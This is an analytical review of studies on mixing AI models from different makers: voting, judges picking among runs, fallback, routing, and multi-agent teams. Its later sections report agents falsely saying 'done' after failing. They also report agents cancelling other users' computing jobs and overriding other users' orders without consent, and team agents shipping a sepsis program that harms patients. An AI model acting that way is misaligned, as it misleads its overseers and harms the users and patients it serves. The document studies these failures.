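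On one problem, programs were drawn from pools that failed about once in 100,000 inputs. Pairing two model-written programs cut the failure rate by a factor of 119, two human-written programs by 212, and one of each by 407. If the programs had failed independently, pairing would have cut the rate by a factor of 100,000. On another problem, where programs failed about once in 10,000 inputs, pairing a human-written program with a model-written one cut the rate by a factor of 6,342, fairly close to the 10,000 expected from independent failures.

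A model's program may therefore be best paired with one written by a human. The comparison is weaker evidence about pairing models from rival companies, which learn from much of the same text and presumably resemble one another more than a programmer from years ago.

### Why long tasks are harder to combine

Agents can vote only on answers that can be compared, and a month of bookkeeping doesn't produce such answers. One agent may record a refund as a negative sale and another may record it as an expense. Either is acceptable, but a ledger built by majority vote on each line could count the refund twice or leave it out. The agents can also end up in different situations, such as when one has written to a supplier and another hasn't, and a vote on what to do next then makes little sense.

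A system could instead keep a single run and check each step before the agent moves on. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tests this with the model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The agent solved 75.5% without checking. With every step checked, it solved 76.2% in one setting and 76.0% in another, at more than twice the cost. A difference of three or four tasks could easily be chance. When the agent could call the checker as a tool, its success rate fell to about 70%.

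### Choosing among finished runs

The more common approach is to let several agents finish and then have a judge pick one result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests this across families on the same 500 problems. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every problem once, and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among the results:

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
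| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% |
| Run chosen by the judge | 78.2% |
| Oracle selection | 84.4% |

The judge's choices beat the best single model by 1.4 points, or seven problems. Mixing models helped here, but the gain was small and required three runs per problem. The judge closed only a quarter of the gap between the models' average and oracle selection.

Repeated runs of a single model can produce a gap nearly as large. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, oracle selection among three runs of MiniMax-M2.7 reached 82.2%, 6.7 points above that model's average. The mixed group's gap was 8.3 points. The two experiments used different versions of MiniMax and may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that most of the gap comes from having three attempts and only a little from using models from three makers. It also strengthens the suspicion that luck explains part of Toloka's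 gap between 48% for the best model and 69% for oracle selection among six.

The ShellBench results are similar. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of its three attempts on 75% of tasks, so a perfect judge choosing among those attempts could have raised its score by 12.5 percentage points over a single attempt, without a second model.

A good judge can recover much of this. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a model that chose among its own runs using the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Its scores improved on all six benchmarks. On part of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it recovered about 70% of the gap between a single run and always picking the best of three. The method worked much better there than on software, perhaps because an obscure fact is often easy to confirm once someone has found it.

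### When a mixture beats its best member

Suppose two models each complete 80% of tasks and fail independently. Both succeed on 64% of tasks, and exactly one succeeds on 32%. If a judge picks the successful run in three-quarters of the cases where only one succeeds, the pair completes 88% of tasks.

If the second model completes only 60% of tasks, the pair completes 81% with the same judge, barely more than the stronger model alone. With a judge that is right less than 73% of the time, the pair would do worse than the stronger model alone. If each model completes 80% of tasks but they mostly fail on the same ones, so that exactly one succeeds on only 8% of tasks, the pair completes 82% with the same judge.

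Mixing model families therefore helps when the models are about equally strong, they make different errors, and there is a way to identify the better run. The three models in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* were almost equally strong and left room for improvement, so the judge was probably the main limit. In the Colombian law test, the models were too unequal in strength for a simple vote to work well.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li et al., 2025) makes the best-known case against mixing. In a Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and another model combines their answers into one. Drawing all the answers from the single best model instead scored 6.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, and 3.8 points higher on average across tests that included mathematics and code. Li and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the quality of the answers, and adding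 other models often lowers the average quality.

The evidence is partial and comes from studies of code. Nogueira and colleagues found that copies of one model achieved less of the possible gain than different models did. Kodati and colleagues, cited by Ron and colleagues, solved more problems by drawing candidate programs from several models than from one.

These results are compatible. Adding another model brings different errors but may also bring more of them, so whether mixing helps depends on how much weaker the added model is. Li and colleagues' advice also assumes that the owner knows which model is best. On a new kind of long task, the owner may not know, and a mixture then reduces the risk of relying on a bad choice. The Colombian law vote beat most of its members, and Ron and colleagues' groups of three were protected from the worst program, without anyone having to know in advance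 which member to trust.

### Fallback, review and routing

Fallback means giving a task to a second model only when the first one fails. It costs less than running both every time, but it requires a way to detect failures. In the study of coding agents under changing requirements, each model completed 43 of 61 tasks and a typical pair shared 12 failures, so a fallback that detected every failure would complete 49. In practice, this would require tests that reveal the six failures the second model could fix, and a second attempt by the same model might have fixed some of those too.

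The agent's own report is a poor trigger for switching to another model, since most models in Toloka's study said "done" almost as often after failing as after succeeding. Claude models did hand back some tasks, but few other models could solve those either, so switching at that point would rarely help.

On a long task, the second agent may also have to deal with the first agent's mistakes. If the first agent deleted a file, the second needs an earlier copy. If the second agent reads the first's notes, it may adopt the same behavior, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it took over stock trading from a drifting agent. Starting over avoids both problems but discards any good work the first agent did.

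A second model can also review the work without waiting for a failure. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose answers resemble their own, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from another family. But models from different makers may still make the same errors. In the AI Village, a false belief spread through a group of agents from several makers. Review is also limited because even leading models usually can't find where a long software or terminal run first went wrong.

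*LLM-as-a-Verifier* provides some direct evidence, because its judge reviewed runs by models from its own maker and two others. But the judge only had to choose a run, which is easier than telling an agent how to repair one. A fair test of whether family matters would have Claude, GPT and Gemini reviewers each examine the same runs from all three makers. Otherwise, a result that seems to favour outside reviewers might only show that one reviewer was better.

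Routing sends each task to the model that should do it best. It avoids running each task several times, but it works only if models have different and predictable strengths. In Toloka's results, picking the best model for each domain in hindsight beat using the best overall model by only 2.2 points. In the Colombian law test, the models ranked in largely the same order in all ten areas of law, so a router would have had few differences to use.

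Where model families do fail differently, routing each task to the model that suits it might help more. On long medical records, for example, recent Claude models gave the most complete answers and GPT models the most accurate ones, so the choice depends on whether missing facts or wrong facts matter more. The choice has to be based on results from similar tasks, though. Claude Fable 5 had the best single run of a simulated software company but was mediocre at running a vending machine.

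Changing what a model is given may also matter more than changing the model. In Wind and colleagues' study, the conditions in which models answered explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, and the model family explained 9%. For errors that could harm a patient, conditions explained 45% and family 8%. Two of the six conditions included explanations written to support the right answer, which inflates the share for conditions. Even so, an agent's owner should probably check that it has the right documents before paying for a second model family.

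### Teams that divide the work

Agents in a team change a shared piece of work rather than producing separate results for a judge to compare, so one agent's failure can become another's starting point. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents. The teams mixed roles, but every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, so the study tests the effect of dividing the work, not of mixing families.

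In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445. The task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

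Each team had one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about five for Opus 4.1, and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's team was three points worse than a single agent, while the other four models' teams were 12 to 17 points worse.

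So the same version had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. If the gap varies that much between tasks for one version, we can't infer a family trait from a single team experiment.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. On average across models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. That difference fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less in the news task.

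Review by teammates didn't reliably help in either task. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, peer review among programmers, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. With both measures, teams did almost as well as single agents on nearly every model.

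The lower safety score partly reflects a trade-off, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. Teams made this trade-off differently from the same model working alone. A reviewer from another family might have caught more problems, or it might have stuck to its assigned part as the Claude agents did. A study with only Claude models can't show which would have happened.

### Teams that serve different people

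*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents that work for different users but share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. It tests Claude, GPT and Qwen models and reports results for each model separately. The main comparisons vary the number of agents and how they communicate, and none is between a mixed-family team and a single-family one.

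The clinic was fully booked, so an agent could help an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment. An attempt succeeded if the urgent patient got a slot in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the harder version, the facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls:

| | Coordinator | One agent per caller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
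| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

Every model did worse in a team than alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best coordinator, lost almost 36 points, while Qwen lost eight. Someone who picked team members by their individual scores would have chosen Sol and got a weaker team than with Opus or Qwen.

The two Claude models also failed differently from each other. When Opus 5 missed a deadline, it had usually booked the patient for a later day. Sonnet 5 more often offered an alternative, such as a waiting list or advice on self-care. In 80% of Opus's missed cases, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, compared with 47% of Sonnet's, so Opus's problem was mostly a failure to act.

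Makers differed more clearly when agents shared an overnight computing budget. The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 and Opus 5 never did so. A Claude model judged whether the other user had consented, and nobody checked its labels against human judgments. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

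Claude's restraint with other people's work did not carry over to shared food orders and travel bookings. There, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 72% of runs with Opus 5 and 74% with Sonnet 5, compared with 65% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 77% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

Runs in which agents took over other users' jobs usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because an agent was setting priorities. In larger teams, the problem was that most agents did nothing. The share of agents that did something fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

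Changing the rules helped a great deal, even with the same models. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, and that of Sonnet 5's teams from 65.3% to 91.8%. In the food and travel tasks, agents often placed the order before reading a message about what someone wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns and Sonnet 5 in 62.3%.

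They also reran the failures with nothing changed, and Opus succeeded 45.5% of the time, Sonnet 30.3%. Without that control, someone who replaced the failed agents with agents from another maker could have credited the new family with successes that retrying the same model would have produced.

A useful next experiment would be to put Claude and GPT agents in the same computing team. Agents that never touch anyone else's jobs would then share a budget with agents that often do, and the more assertive agents might take the resources. Seven of ten agents died in Emergence World's mixed town, so cautious members don't necessarily make a mixed group safe. In a shared office, a lead agent with clear authority might prevent that outcome, whichever company made the other agents.
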